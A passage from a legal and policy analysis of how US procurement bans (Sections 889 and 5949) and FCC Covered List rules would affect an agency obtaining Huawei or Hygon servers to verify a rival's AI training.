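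The waiver covered only low-risk products and services, such as food, clothing, maintenance and construction materials that are not electronic, according to the Security Industry Association's *New Compliance Deadline for Sec. 889 (a)(1)(B)* (2020). An early account in JD Supra (2020) described it too broadly, as lifting Section 889 for the whole department.

On 29 September Ratcliffe extended the waiver to 30 September 2022, changing only the end date, according to PilieroMazza's *DOD Extends Section 889 Waiver to September 30, 2022* (2020). The extended waiver covered classes of purchases, identified by the government's product service codes, rather than named suppliers. *Impact on Construction Unclear* (2020), from the construction trade association AGC, notes that no public guidance explained what counted as "low risk". NDIA (2020) complained that the extension left out most of its members.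 The department told Inside Defense that it wasn't seeking waivers for other kinds of purchases. The waiver then ran out, and the department would need a new request and grant for any further relief, according to Mayer Brown's *Expired* (2022).

This case supports a waiver for a category of contracts, which a verification programme might want, but it is otherwise a weak precedent. The waiver let a company that sold food to the army keep a Huawei router in one of its own offices. It didn't let the army buy the router. Ratcliffe also chose purchases where the Chinese equipment hardly mattered to the work, whereas in verification the agency would rely on the Chinese processor for its evidence.

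### Waivers for work overseas

USAID, then the US foreign aid agency, worked in some countries where every phone and internet provider used banned equipment, so anyone working there had to use it too. USAID estimated that nearly 70% of its missions relied on such providers, according to InterAction, an alliance of aid organisations.

The Director gave USAID a waiver for internet and phone services that was first due to end on 30 September 2020. USAID (2020) told its partners that it had approval to extend the waiver by two years, and a later version runs to 30 September 2028. According to a USAID notice reproduced in Humentum's *Section 889 Update* (2022), the version from October 2022 allows the cost of covered services under grants only where no eligible alternative is available. USAID urges recipients in the notice to keep records showing that they had no alternative.

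The State Department also had a waiver until September 2022, with a different scope, according to Devex's *Section 889 US Chinese telecoms clause causing chaos for NGOs*. Devex explains that both agencies had to seek waivers for their grant programmes from the Director because agency heads could grant them only for contracts. Cynthia Smith of Humentum, an association for aid groups, wrote that State was requesting another six years. It is unclear whether State got the extension.

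USAID told partners in October 2020 that the law and regulations "do not allow for blanket waivers" (USAID 2020). That may have been true of agency heads, who granted waivers case by case, but it wasn't true of the Director of National Intelligence. By then the Director had waived the ban for USAID's phone and internet services and for whole categories of defence purchases.

The USAID waiver is the closest precedent for verification. The aid groups could not remove the equipment because it belonged to foreign phone companies, and the Director allowed them to rely on it for about eight years because they had no alternative. An American verifier would also depend on other people's machines. Phone service is incidental to aid work, though, whereas the verifier's main task would be to get information it can trust from those machines.

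In litigation over the USAID waiver in early 2025, the government listed the Director's waivers to date as USAID's, the expired Defense Department waiver and "possibly" one for the State Department. The statute doesn't require the Director to publish waivers, so any granted since then could be hard to find.

### Whether a waiver protects a contractor's other work

That litigation began with QED Group, a contractor that does business as Q2 Impact. Its work for USAID in Egypt required it to use local networks that contained covered equipment, and USAID applied its waiver to the contract. When the company then bid for a place on a government-wide services contract run by the General Services Administration (GSA), it disclosed its use of those networks, and GSA disqualified it.

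The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears protests about federal contracts, sided with GSA in November 2024. GAO reasoned in *QED Group LLC d/b/a Q2 Impact* (2024) that waivers are granted "on a one-time basis", so a company can't use one agency's waiver for another agency's contract.

The company then went to the Court of Federal Claims and won on this point. Silfen (2025), in *The QED Group LLC v. The United States*, found that GSA's case relied almost entirely on rules for waivers by agency heads. The Director's waivers aren't limited to one occasion, and Silfen thought that making the Director approve the same equipment for the same use twice would be "oddly redundant". She held that a waiver covers particular equipment for use under a particular contract, and that other agencies may still hire the contractor if it doesn't use covered equipment elsewhere. Bloomberg Law's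 *Federal Contractor Drops Solicitation Exclusion Claims as ‘Moot’* (2025) reports that the parties dropped the case in April 2025 after GSA gave the company a contract. No appeals court therefore reviewed her reading.

If Silfen is right, a waiver for the verification work would also protect a national laboratory contractor's other federal contracts, as long as the server was used only for that work. An agency with a sensitive project could still exclude such a contractor in its request for bids.

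### Could the Director allow lasting reliance on Huawei hardware?

The Defense Department waiver gave contractors time to replace their equipment, whereas a verification regime might need Huawei hardware for as long as the agreement lasts. How long a waiver for verification would have to last depends on which part of Section 889 applies.

Part A restricts acquiring equipment but not using it, so a waiver of a few months might be enough for a purchase or a loan. A replacement machine would need another waiver. Under Part B, a laboratory that used Huawei servers for ten years would need a waiver in force each time the agency signed, extended or renewed the laboratory's contract.

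The best argument that the Director can grant such a long waiver is that Congress put strict limits on waivers by agency heads but applied none of them to the Director in the next paragraph. Courts usually assume that such a difference is deliberate. A year earlier, Congress had also written a much tighter waiver for a separate ban covering nuclear deterrence and homeland defence. The Secretary of Defense may waive that ban for only one year and must certify to Congress that the department is removing the equipment, according to the Pentagon's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026). Checking whether a rival is secretly training powerful AI systems also seems at least as closely connected to national security as buying clothing.

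Opponents would argue that Section 889 is meant to get this equipment out of the government's supply chain. To them, a waiver that lets an agency bring in Huawei hardware and depend on it indefinitely looks more like an amendment to the statute, which only Congress can make. The documented waivers all had end dates, and Ratcliffe asked for a plan to find alternatives, which gives this argument some support. In the QED case, the government made a similar argument about phasing out equipment. Silfen replied that the phase-out requirement appears only in the agency heads' waiver power, and that courts can't add policies Congress left out.

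There is also some doubt whether the Director can waive Part A, because the sentence doesn't specify which prohibitions it covers. The standard contract clause that GAO describes allows waivers of both parts and refers to the FAR section that includes the Director's power, so the officials who wrote the FAR evidently thought the Director could waive either part.

The legal case for a long waiver seems stronger than the case against it. A bigger problem is that the waiver would depend on one official's judgement. A later Director could refuse to renew it, or perhaps withdraw it, while the agreement still required the United States to take part in verification. A series of renewable waivers may be good enough for testing, but it would be an unreliable basis for a commitment to China meant to last decades.

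### What a request would have to contain

Congress prescribed no form for a request to the Director. Under the model text in *FAR Overhaul*, a contracting officer who is pursuing a waiver can't award the contract until written approval arrives. If the waiver covers only some of the products, the officer has to identify them when asking for bids. This text, Ratcliffe's questions to the Defense Department and Silfen's opinion suggest that a request for verification work should contain at least the following:

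- The prohibitions to be waived. A purchase or loan needs a waiver of Part A, and a laboratory that uses the hardware needs one of Part B. A grant that pays for the hardware needs a waiver of the separate ban on spending grant money.
- The equipment, down to the model and any Huawei network parts inside it.
- The contract, the contractor, the place and the use. Permission to attack a server in a test may not extend to relying on the same server to check reports from China.
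- The national security case, including why American or jointly built hardware would not do.
- The risks and the measures against them. The government worried in the QED case that covered equipment could compromise a contractor's other systems, so the agency should explain how it would keep the server off the laboratory's networks.
- An end date and a plan for alternatives. For a test server, the plan could be to destroy the machine when the work finishes. For long-term verification, the agency would have to admit that it has no removal date, and could offer regular reviews and research into replacements.

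An agency that wanted both to test Huawei hardware and to rely on it would probably do best to make two waiver requests. The first would cover a few servers for testing, with a fixed end date. It would require little from the Director beyond what earlier waivers allowed, except on Part A. The second would cover relying on the hardware under an agreement, and could include what engineers found when they tried to make the test servers report false information.

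## Section 5949: the ban on products containing SMIC chips from December 2027

From 23 December 2027, Section 5949 of the 2023 National Defense Authorization Act may forbid agencies to buy Hygon servers, which Section 889 probably allows because it covers only telecommunications and video surveillance equipment. Section 5949 applies to electronic products of every kind, depending on which company designed, made or supplied the chips inside. The ban includes an American company's server if it contains a single chip from Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a Chinese company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Section 5949 would allow a Huawei server with no chips from covered companies, though buying it would still be a problem under Section 889.

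### What the statute forbids

Section 5949, as it appears in the U.S. Code, places two bans on the heads of executive agencies. One, the inclusion ban, says they may not "procure or obtain" electronic parts, products or services that include covered semiconductor products or services, or extend or renew a contract for them. Unlike Section 889, Section 5949 applies regardless of how important the part is to the product, so a power chip worth a few cents counts as much as the main processor.

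Section 5949's ban on products that use other products containing covered chips applies only to critical systems, which are mainly government computer systems for military and intelligence work. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), a proposed rule to implement Section 5949, gives the example of a drone's ground control station. If the drone contains an SMIC chip, an agency may not buy the station for a critical system, even if every chip in the station is American.

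Covington's *NDAA Prohibits Government Purchase and Use of Certain Semiconductors* (2023), a law firm alert published soon after the statute passed, described many aspects of the bans as unclear. One open question was whether contractors would have to stop using covered chips in their own operations, as Part B of Section 889 requires for Huawei equipment. National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips* concludes from the proposed rule that they would not.

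### The named companies and the power to add others

The statute names SMIC and two memory makers, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and Yangtze Memory Technologies Corp (YMTC), along with their subsidiaries, affiliates and successors. CXMT makes the working memory computers use while running, and YMTC makes flash memory for storage drives. The ban covers chips that these companies "designed, produced, or provided", so it includes a processor that Huawei designs and SMIC fabricates.

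The government can also add companies with ties to the Chinese government, using much the same test as Section 889. Under Section 5949, either the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of Commerce may add them, so one more official could add Hygon than under Section 889. A determination takes effect only once it appears in the Federal Register.

If either Secretary added Hygon, it would no longer matter much who fabricates Hygon's processors, because the statute covers chips that added companies "produced or provided". This wording omits "designed", but a company that sells a chip has surely provided it. Neither Secretary appears to have added Hygon or Huawei so far. The FAR Council says the Commerce Department will list added companies on a website, but the proposed rule has only a placeholder for the address.

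### Who makes the chips in Huawei and Hygon machines

Huawei and Hygon do not routinely say which factories make their processors, so outsiders rely on trade reports and on teardowns, in which engineers open a chip's package and examine the silicon. This evidence is fairly good for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, weaker for its Kunpeng processors and poor for Hygon's processors.

TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, made the original Ascend 910 and the Kunpeng 920 until US export rules cut Huawei off in 2020. Analysts generally think that SMIC has made most Ascend chips since then, although some later ones reportedly contain TSMC silicon that reached Huawei through an intermediary. SMIC is also the most likely maker of newer Kunpeng processors, mainly because few other factories would be able and allowed to make them. Hygon based its first processors on a design licensed from AMD, and the American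 company GlobalFoundries reportedly fabricated them. It's unclear who makes Hygon's current processors, and SMIC is only a plausible guess.

The maker of the memory is even harder to identify. Ascend accelerators have used high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips packaged beside the processor) from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. The United States restricted exports of this memory to China in late 2024, and Huawei has since announced its own without making clear who fabricates it. Ordinary server memory and storage drives are standard parts, and their brand can change from one batch of servers to the next. A new Chinese server quite likely contains CXMT or YMTC parts, but an agency would have to inspect it to be sure.

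An agency should expect a current Ascend card to contain SMIC-made chips, and should treat a Kunpeng or Hygon processor as suspect until someone has examined that model. The examination usually destroys a chip, and from December 2027 an agency may be barred from obtaining one. It would do better to commission the teardown before then, or to use a commercial testing firm, whose services the proposed rule might leave out of the ban.

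### One server, part by part

Suppose that in January 2028 an agency orders a server with a Hygon processor and one Ascend accelerator card. The seller would have to consider at least these parts:

| Part | How a covered chip could get in | Could the seller replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor, including the secure processor inside it | SMIC may have fabricated it | No, because the engineers want to test this chip |
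| Accelerator card | SMIC probably fabricated the main chip, and the memory may come from a covered company | No, for the same reason |
| Working memory | The modules may carry CXMT chips | Yes, with modules from Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron |
| Storage drive | The drive may use YMTC flash | Yes |
| Network card | SMIC may have made the controller or a supporting chip | Usually |
| Small chips on the motherboard that manage power, start-up and remote control | SMIC makes simple chips as well as processors | Only by redesigning the board |

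A single covered part brings the whole server under Section 5949's inclusion ban. If SMIC made the processor, replacing the memory and the drive would be easy but would not free the server from the ban. The small chips could well be the hardest to trace, since a motherboard carries dozens of them and its manufacturer may buy the same part from several suppliers.

Section 5949 treats the network card, which was a major problem under Section 889, like any other part. An agency that removed the card to avoid the Section 889 ban would still face the Section 5949 ban unless the rest of the machine were also free of covered chips.

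An older machine might be allowed under Section 5949. A second-hand Kunpeng 920 server from 2019 probably has a TSMC processor and might have Korean or American memory. But its firmware and security features may differ from those of the machines in Chinese data centres today, so a test on it would be weaker evidence about those machines.

### The proposed rule of February 2026

Congress told the FAR Council to write regulations by December 2025. The council proposed them on 17 February 2026 and took comments until 20 April. It does not appear to have issued a final rule by early October 2026. The statute sets the starting date, so a late rule would not by itself postpone the bans. Congress could still move the date or change the bans in an annual defence act, so an agency should check the current text before relying on the details below.

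A missing rule would matter for small and commercial purchases, because other procurement statutes exempt them from new laws of this kind unless officials decide in writing that the laws should apply. The Council intends to make that decision for small purchases and commercial products, and the Administrator for Federal Procurement Policy intends to do the same for off-the-shelf goods. The ban would then apply even to micro-purchases, very small purchases that officials often make with a government charge card. If these decisions were not in place by December 2027, an agency might be able to argue that the ban did not yet cover buying one server on the open market.

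The Council would exempt commercial services other than information technology and telecommunications, because otherwise the ban could cover things like hotel rooms. It would also exempt electronic services incidental to a contract, such as the contractor's payroll. Noncommercial services would stay covered, probably including the custom research that a national laboratory does for the government.

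**Equipment already in place.** Section 5949 lets an agency keep covered chips that were in its equipment before the ban began and use them for the life of that equipment. An agency that bought a Hygon server in the summer of 2027 could therefore test it for years. The proposed rule appears to go further by also allowing replacement components and spare parts for old equipment. But the statute protects only "such" chips, meaning those already in the equipment, so a court might not accept that a new SMIC processor bought in 2030 is protected as a spare. Engineers who expect to destroy chips in testing would be safer buying enough of them before the ban begins.

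**Products with no alternative.** In response to industry comments, the Council would exempt until 23 December 2028 commercial products that have no alternative source. The exemption is presumably meant to give manufacturers time to redesign their products. But its wording also fits the purchase of Chinese hardware for testing fairly well, since only Hygon can supply a Hygon processor. A sceptical lawyer would reply that the exemption is for agencies that need a server and can't find one without covered chips, not for an agency that wants the covered chips themselves. Under the proposal, the government determines whether an exception applies, so the agency could at least argue for the exemption within government.

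Before making an offer, a seller would also have to make a reasonable inquiry into whether its products include covered chips. As in the proposed rule for Section 889, the seller would check information it already has and would not need an audit. If it lacked the information, it would have to ask its direct supplier to certify the product, and it could rely on that certificate unless it had reason to doubt it. An American dealer who wanted to sell an agency a Kunpeng server would have reason to doubt almost any certificate saying the server had no covered chips, because the trade press has widely linked Huawei's chips to SMIC.

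The dealer could still make the offer if it disclosed what it knew, including which facilities designed, fabricated, packaged and tested the chip. The agency would then decide whether an exception applied, ask for a waiver or buy from someone else. A contractor that discovered a covered chip after winning the contract would have to report it within 72 hours. The statute allows up to 60 days for critical systems, but the Council chose the shorter period and applied it to all covered products and services. A contractor that reports on time is safe from civil liability if another company made the product. If the contractor made or assembled the product itself, it is protected only if it made a documented effort to find and remove the covered chips.

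### Would a verification computer be a critical system?

The U.S. Code defines a critical system mainly as a "national security system", a term from an older statute on government computing. The proposed rule reproduces that statute's definition, which covers computer and telecommunications systems that the government operates for intelligence, cryptologic work related to national security or the command of military forces, or as part of a weapon. It also covers systems critical to military or intelligence work in other ways, but not routine administrative systems. The Federal Acquisition Security Council or the Defense Department may designate other systems as critical.

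That list does not include treaty verification by name, so whether the computer qualifies depends on who runs it and how its results are used. It would clearly qualify if an intelligence agency ran it. It would probably also qualify if the State Department or the Energy Department ran it and its results went into intelligence assessments. Such use seems hard to avoid, because analysts would have to weigh the results alongside other intelligence.

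A civilian office that only checked signatures and passed the results to an international inspectorate would have a better case that it falls outside the definition. Checking a signature uses cryptography, but "cryptologic activities related to national security" more naturally means making and breaking codes. A test server in a laboratory is also less likely to fall under the definition than the working system, unless the test itself is an intelligence project.

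Under the proposal, the agency office that needs the equipment first identifies which systems are critical, and the contracting officer then tells bidders. The agency should assume that its working verification computer will be critical, because it would be awkward to argue that a system meant to detect a rival's secret AI training is not.

Section 5949's inclusion ban forbids agencies from buying servers that contain SMIC chips, regardless of that classification. The classification does matter for American equipment that works with servers in China.

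### Who may waive Section 5949

Section 5949 gives waiver powers to many more officials than Section 889 now does:

| Official | Whom the official must consult | Finding | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary of Defense, or Director of National Intelligence | Nobody | The waiver is in the critical national security interests of the United States | No limit in the statute |
| Secretary of Commerce, Homeland Security or Energy | The Director of National Intelligence or the Secretary of Defense | The same | No limit in the statute |
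| Head of the agency concerned | The Secretary of Commerce on supply; the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence on security | No compliant product is available when needed at an acceptable price, and the waiver could not reasonably be expected to compromise critical national security interests | Two years at most, renewable |

The head of the agency that grants a waiver must report it to committees and leaders of Congress within 30 days, with a justification.

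The agency head's power suits testing, because no compliant product can replace a Hygon processor when the aim is to study one, and an isolated machine in a locked laboratory poses little risk. Long-term reliance on Chinese-rooted hardware would be harder to justify. Compliant American processors exist, so the agency would have to explain that they are no substitute because China won't report through them. It would also have to show that depending on a rival's chips does not endanger the interests the agreement is supposed to protect.

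The other officials need only one finding, but it is stricter than the one for Section 889 because the waiver must be in the critical national security interests, not just the national security interests. The proposed definition of critical interests makes this slightly easier to show, because it includes interests with a critical impact on foreign relations. An agreement to limit dangerous AI training would arguably qualify.

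These five officials probably have to wait until 23 December 2027 to use their power, because the statute limits it with nearly the same phrase about dates as the Director's power under Section 889. The agency head's power has no such phrase, so an agency that wants protection from the first day of the ban should probably start with that power.

The Energy Secretary could waive Section 5949 for work at the national laboratories after consulting one other official, but for a Huawei server, the Director of National Intelligence would also have to waive Section 889. The FAR Council describes waivers as a bridge to compliance and "not an indefinite reprieve". The statute doesn't contain that limit, and it lets agency heads renew their waivers any number of times. Officials who dislike lasting reliance on Chinese chips would still quote the Council's remark.

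### The four arrangements after December 2027

Once the ban begins in December 2027, an agency should assume that Section 5949 forbids it to buy a Huawei or Hygon server unless it has a waiver or can show where every chip came from. Section 5949 does not restrict purchases made before then. If no other law prevents it, an agency interested in Hygon hardware therefore has about fourteen months from October 2026 to buy test machines that it may keep after the ban begins.

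The ban probably covers loans and gifts, though this depends on the same disputed word, "obtain", as in Section 889. A new argument against this reading is that the agency head's waiver depends on what is available "to be procured" at market prices, which suggests that Congress was thinking about purchases. If a server arrived on loan in 2027, before the ban took effect, the agency could presumably keep it. Renewing the loan in 2029 might be prohibited, because the statute also forbids an agency to extend or renew a contract to obtain covered products. A loan that covered the whole testing period from the start would not need renewing.

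Under Section 5949, the safest arrangement is again to read reports from hardware that stays in China. However, the proposed rule defines an electronic service as any service that uses electronic products. On a very literal reading, an agency that receives regular reports from SMIC-made chips in a Chinese data centre is obtaining such a service. That reading would also stop agencies from receiving email from anyone whose computer contains an SMIC chip, so a court seems very unlikely to adopt it. As under Section 889, an agency should still avoid paying the vendor to check the reports, because the proposed rule covers information technology services.

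The drone example is the more serious difficulty. A ground station sends a drone commands and receives data back, much as a verification computer sends a random number to a server in China and receives a signed report. If a contractor built a special device for that exchange and the agency installed it in a critical system, Section 5949's critical-system ban might apply even though the device contained no Chinese parts. The agency could answer that the device only reads what another government chooses to send and doesn't control the server. Its case would be stronger if it used an ordinary computer, bought for general purposes, and software written by its own staff. For a purpose-built device, it should ask for a waiver.

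Section 5949 restricts contractors less than Section 889 does. A laboratory contractor that studies a Hygon server in a privately funded project does not put its other federal contracts at risk because, as the National Law Review notes, the critical-system ban is not a general ban on use. The inclusion ban still applies if the contractor buys the server for the agency and delivers it. It may apply even without delivery, since the government often owns the equipment that laboratory contractors buy with federal money.

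If the contractor instead keeps the server and gives the agency only a written assessment, the agency is buying a service, and the dispute would be over whether a test includes the machine under test. It probably does not, just as a crash test report does not include a car. The proposed rule would also let a contractor keep using equipment it acquired before 23 December 2027, which gives laboratories the same reason to buy early. A contractor that buys later may have to bear the cost, because the statute directs the Council to make spending on covered chips unallowable under federal contracts.

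A grant to a university is also possible under Section 5949, which has no counterpart to the part of Section 889 that restricts grant money. The bans apply to what an agency procures or obtains, and a university that buys a Hygon server for its own public research has not obtained anything for the agency. A cautious lawyer might still ask why the section includes a clause saying that grant recipients need not replace chips they already have, if the bans could never affect them.

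## The FCC Covered List and its 2026 rule on components

The Covered List keeps certain communications equipment off the American market for all buyers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks and devices that emit radio energy, publishes the list and refuses to approve the equipment on it. Although the list doesn't govern federal purchasing, it matters to an agency with a waiver of Section 889, because the agency would still have to get its Huawei server into the country. Since October 2026 the FCC has also refused to approve many devices from other companies if they contain a Huawei chip.

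### How equipment gets on the list

The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 requires the FCC to publish the Covered List, but others decide what goes on it. Each entry must be based on a finding of unacceptable risk by a national security agency, an interagency body with appropriate expertise or the Commerce Department, or on Congress's choice of companies in Section 889. In 2026 a commenter asked the FCC to add the chipmakers named in Section 5949. The FCC stated in its *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) that it has no authority to add companies on its own initiative.

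The statute also requires that listed equipment be capable of routing or revealing users' data, letting someone disrupt a network remotely, or otherwise posing an unacceptable risk. The last criterion is so broad that it probably excludes very little.

Telephone and internet companies can't spend FCC subsidies on listed equipment. This limit does not apply to research grants from other agencies, but Section 889 already restricts those grants.

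The Secure Equipment Act of 2021 has much wider effects because it ordered the FCC to stop authorizing covered equipment. Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone may import, market or sell them in the United States. This includes computers as well as radios, because any fast digital circuit gives off some radio energy as a side effect. *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, concludes that refusing authorization effectively bars covered devices from the country.

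A supplier can often authorize a computer by testing it and declaring that it complies with FCC rules. Companies on the Covered List must instead apply for certification, in which an outside body reviews the application. This requirement covers even products that would otherwise need no authorization. Huawei would therefore need certification to sell a server in the United States even if the server didn't count as telecommunications equipment.

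### Huawei is on the list and Hygon is not

Huawei's entry dates from 12 March 2021. In the list the FCC (2026) published on 8 July, it covers "Telecommunications equipment produced or provided by Huawei Technologies Company", as well as telecommunications and video surveillance services that Huawei provides or that use its equipment. The wording follows Section 889, so it applies whatever the equipment is for, and it is similarly unclear whether a bare server or an accelerator counts as telecommunications equipment.

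Hygon is not on the July list. The FCC treats each company's entry as covering its subsidiaries and affiliates, but Hygon does not seem to be an affiliate of any listed company. Law firms' accounts of later changes, up to late November 2026, don't mention Hygon either.

### How the FCC widened the ban

In 2022 the FCC implemented the Secure Equipment Act with an order ending new authorizations for all of Huawei's telecommunications and video surveillance equipment. The US subsidiaries of Hikvision and Dahua challenged parts of the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. In Hikvision v. FCC (2024), the court found the FCC's definition of "critical infrastructure", which helps determine when those two companies' cameras are covered, "unjustifiably broad". It struck down the definition and left the rest of the order in place. Huawei's entry on the Covered List doesn't depend on that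 definition, so the ruling doesn't help anyone who wants to import a Huawei server. It does show that judges will reject FCC definitions that go further than the statute.

In October 2025 the FCC stopped authorizing any device that contains a listed company's modular transmitter, a self-contained radio unit that manufacturers build into other products. The same order created a procedure for ending imports and sales of models the FCC had already approved, though owners may keep using them. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Expands Covered List Ban* (2026) reported in June that the FCC was banning imports of more Chinese networking gear. The ban apparently applied to older models whose approvals had protected them.

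Until December 2025, the Covered List's entries named companies. Since then, national security officials have had the FCC add whole classes of foreign-made equipment. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes this as a move beyond specific high-risk suppliers. Drones and their critical parts were added first, then routers in March 2026. The law firm Pillsbury reports that power inverters and advanced robots followed on 28 July. A manufacturer can ask the Defense Department, or for some classes the Department of Homeland Security, for a conditional approval that exempts its product.

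No class so far includes servers, processors or accelerators. If officials added a class that did, it would cover Hygon's products without naming Hygon. Some researchers propose using network gateways for verification. A foreign-made gateway might count as a router, although Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) says the router entry covers only consumer-grade models.

### The rule on logic-bearing components

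On 22 July 2026 the FCC adopted the Third Report and Order, which took effect on 13 October. The FCC will no longer authorize a device that contains a "logic-bearing hardware component" from a listed company if it would have refused the same device from that company.

A component is logic-bearing if it uses digital techniques and runs on timing signals faster than 9,000 cycles a second, or if it generates and uses radio-frequency energy to process data. The FCC chose 9,000 cycles a second because it does not regulate radio frequencies below that. Server processors run at billions of cycles a second, so the threshold excludes no processor, accelerator or signing chip that a verifier would care about. It does exclude parts such as housings, cables, simple resistors and plain battery cells. A circuit that manages a battery would probably count as logic-bearing.

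The rule's main limit is the phrase "had such entity produced the device itself". If an American company builds a network switch around a Huawei chip, the FCC must refuse to authorize it, because it would refuse a switch made by Huawei. The rule presumably doesn't apply if the company puts the same chip in a washing machine with no network connection, because a Huawei washing machine would not be telecommunications equipment. The FCC says the rule covers only communications equipment that needs its authorization.

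A server that another company builds around a Kunpeng processor is a harder case. The FCC would have to decide whether it would refuse a Huawei server, which again depends on what counts as telecommunications equipment. Its first enforcement action suggests that it won't read the term narrowly. On 22 October, nine days after the rule took effect, the FCC announced that it had blocked a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter because they contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. The camera is an imperfect precedent because the FCC may have regarded it as video surveillance equipment, but a networked server seems at least as close to a telecommunications network as a dashboard camera. HiSilicon also designs the Kunpeng and Ascend chips, so the FCC would presumably treat those as Huawei's too.

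The rule applies only to new authorizations. Products that the FCC approved earlier may stay on sale unless the agency separately restricts them, and applications pending on 13 October may go ahead unless the applicant changes a logic-bearing part. The rule does not currently cover software or firmware.

The rule also doesn't cover chips from Hygon and SMIC, because neither company is on the Covered List. The FCC considered banning components from any company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, which would have included both. It set the idea aside because it had received little supporting evidence, but left the question open. It also said it would bar devices containing chips from the Section 5949 companies if a national security authority made the necessary finding about those companies' communications equipment. A Hygon server might then lose access to the American market because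 SMIC had made its processor.

### The FCC's case against Chinese roots of trust

The order discusses the kinds of chip that verification depends on. Somos, a company that commented on the proposal, asked the FCC to include trusted platform modules and cryptographic elements. The FCC calls them "quintessential examples" of logic-bearing hardware because their functions, such as generating keys, signing and verifying, are entirely computational. A chip that signed attestation reports for a treaty would perform the same functions.

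The FCC bases its argument on software's dependence on hardware. A chip runs its own firmware below the operating system, so whoever controls the chip may be able to read or change what the software handles. The FCC writes that some components "can serve as, or materially affect, the root of trust". If an attacker compromises one of them, encryption and other software protections may fail too. Malicious circuits could stay dormant for years. Antivirus programs and firewalls generally can't detect them, and a software update can't replace the silicon. The FCC also agrees with commenter Chris McGuire that any single participant in a chip's design or fabrication could introduce such circuits, even if a different company assembles the finished product.

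An American verifier would have the same worries about a Kunpeng or Hygon processor, and officials who oppose relying on one could quote the FCC. However, the order reports no tests of Huawei chips. The FCC reasons from what a hostile manufacturer could do, and cites comments and published research on hardware attacks in general. It is also concerned with ordinary buyers, who cannot inspect the chips in their devices, whereas a laboratory could spend months attacking a Huawei server. The FCC's reasoning is therefore a strong objection to relying on an untested Chinese chip, but only a weak objection to buying one for testing.

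### The industry's objections

Several companies and trade groups complained that "logic-bearing hardware" was too vague. CTIA, which represents the wireless industry, argued that companies could not tell which equipment the FCC would refuse. Garmin, which makes navigation devices, asked for clear limits. In reply, the FCC took nearly all of its definition from a rule on "digital devices" that manufacturers already know. The main change was to add components designed to transmit radio signals. The FCC assigned its engineering office to answer questions about particular parts.

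This mostly answers the complaint, though partly by making the term so broad that almost every digital chip qualifies. A manufacturer may now have more trouble finding out who made a chip than deciding whether it is logic-bearing. Legal 500 points out that there is no complete list of the companies whose components trigger the ban. Huawei's list of affiliates, which it filed with the FCC in 2023 and never updated, leaves out HiSilicon.

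The FCC has proposed that applicants for certification submit a hardware bill of materials, which lists a device's components and their producers. It estimates the cost at up to $10,000 per product. An agency could also use these records to look for the SMIC chips that Section 5949 will ban, but only in products whose makers apply for certification.

CTIA also wanted the FCC to limit the rule to components that can route user traffic or reveal user data, a limit similar to Section 889's second exception. The FCC refused, and gave the example of a compromised encryption chip that does neither but still endangers the device around it. A small signing board that can't route traffic might qualify for the Section 889 exception, but if an American company built the board's Huawei signing chip into a network device, the FCC still could not authorize the device.

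### Equipment for the government's own use

Section 302(c) of the Communications Act exempts devices for use by the US government from Section 302, under which the FCC authorizes equipment. The government must instead acquire them under its own standards for limiting radio interference. On its face, the exemption covers a Huawei server that an agency imports to study.

The FCC's 2022 order casts some doubt on this. In it, the FCC made clear that equipment lacking authorization because of the Covered List could not be imported or marketed, and did not qualify for exemptions from the authorization requirements. If those exemptions included the one for government use, an agency might have no lawful way to bring the server into the country.

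The component rule probably does not override section 302(c)'s exemption for devices for the government's own use, because Congress put that exemption in a statute and the FCC can withdraw only exemptions that it created in its own rules. The Secure Equipment Act doesn't conflict with section 302(c), because it only tells the FCC not to authorize covered equipment, and a device for the government's own use needs no authorization. An opponent could reply that the FCC bases its component rule partly on other sections of the Communications Act, which the exemption doesn't mention. The FCC has not made that argument about government equipment.

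The FCC's import rules also support the exemption. Under 47 CFR 2.1204, an importer may bring in an unauthorized device if it meets one of several conditions, including exclusive use by the US government. The FCC says this condition reflects a statute. It acknowledges that the current conditions don't distinguish covered equipment from anything else, which it regards as a loophole, and it has proposed a separate and shorter list of conditions for covered equipment:

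| Purpose of the import | Current rule | Proposal for covered equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive use by the US government | Allowed | Allowed |
| Testing | Up to 4,000 units of a model, to check compliance with FCC rules, develop products or judge suitability for marketing | Up to 40 units, for testing and evaluation or product development |
| Developing products for the government | No separate condition | Allowed if the products are only for the government or for federal contracts |
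| Re-export | Allowed if the device is solely for export | Allowed on the same basis |
| Personal use | Up to three devices of certain kinds | Under review, and the FCC may end it |

Both versions of the testing condition allow the head of the FCC's engineering office to approve a larger number. The public had until 8 September 2026 to comment and until 21 September to reply to others' comments, according to Mondaq's *FCC “Covered List”监管升级* (2026). The FCC does not appear to have adopted these changes by late November.

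The government-use condition requires "exclusive" use, so someone could argue that it no longer applied if Chinese engineers also used an agency's borrowed server during joint tests, or if the agency later passed the server to a university. The FCC has also asked what documents customs officers would need to confirm that an import is for the government. Until the FCC decides, an agency would be wise to send the shipment with a signed statement of who will use the server and for what.

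### The reported ban on Chinese transceivers

Optical transceivers convert electrical signals into light and back, so machines in a data centre can exchange data over glass fibre. On 4 August 2026, Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on new Chinese models (Quinn, *China, the FCC, and the Logic of Transceivers*). Unnamed officials wanted it in force by the end of the year but warned that they might still change or shelve it. Nine days later the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, urged the FCC not to add transceivers to the Covered List, arguing that a shortage could disrupt data centre construction.

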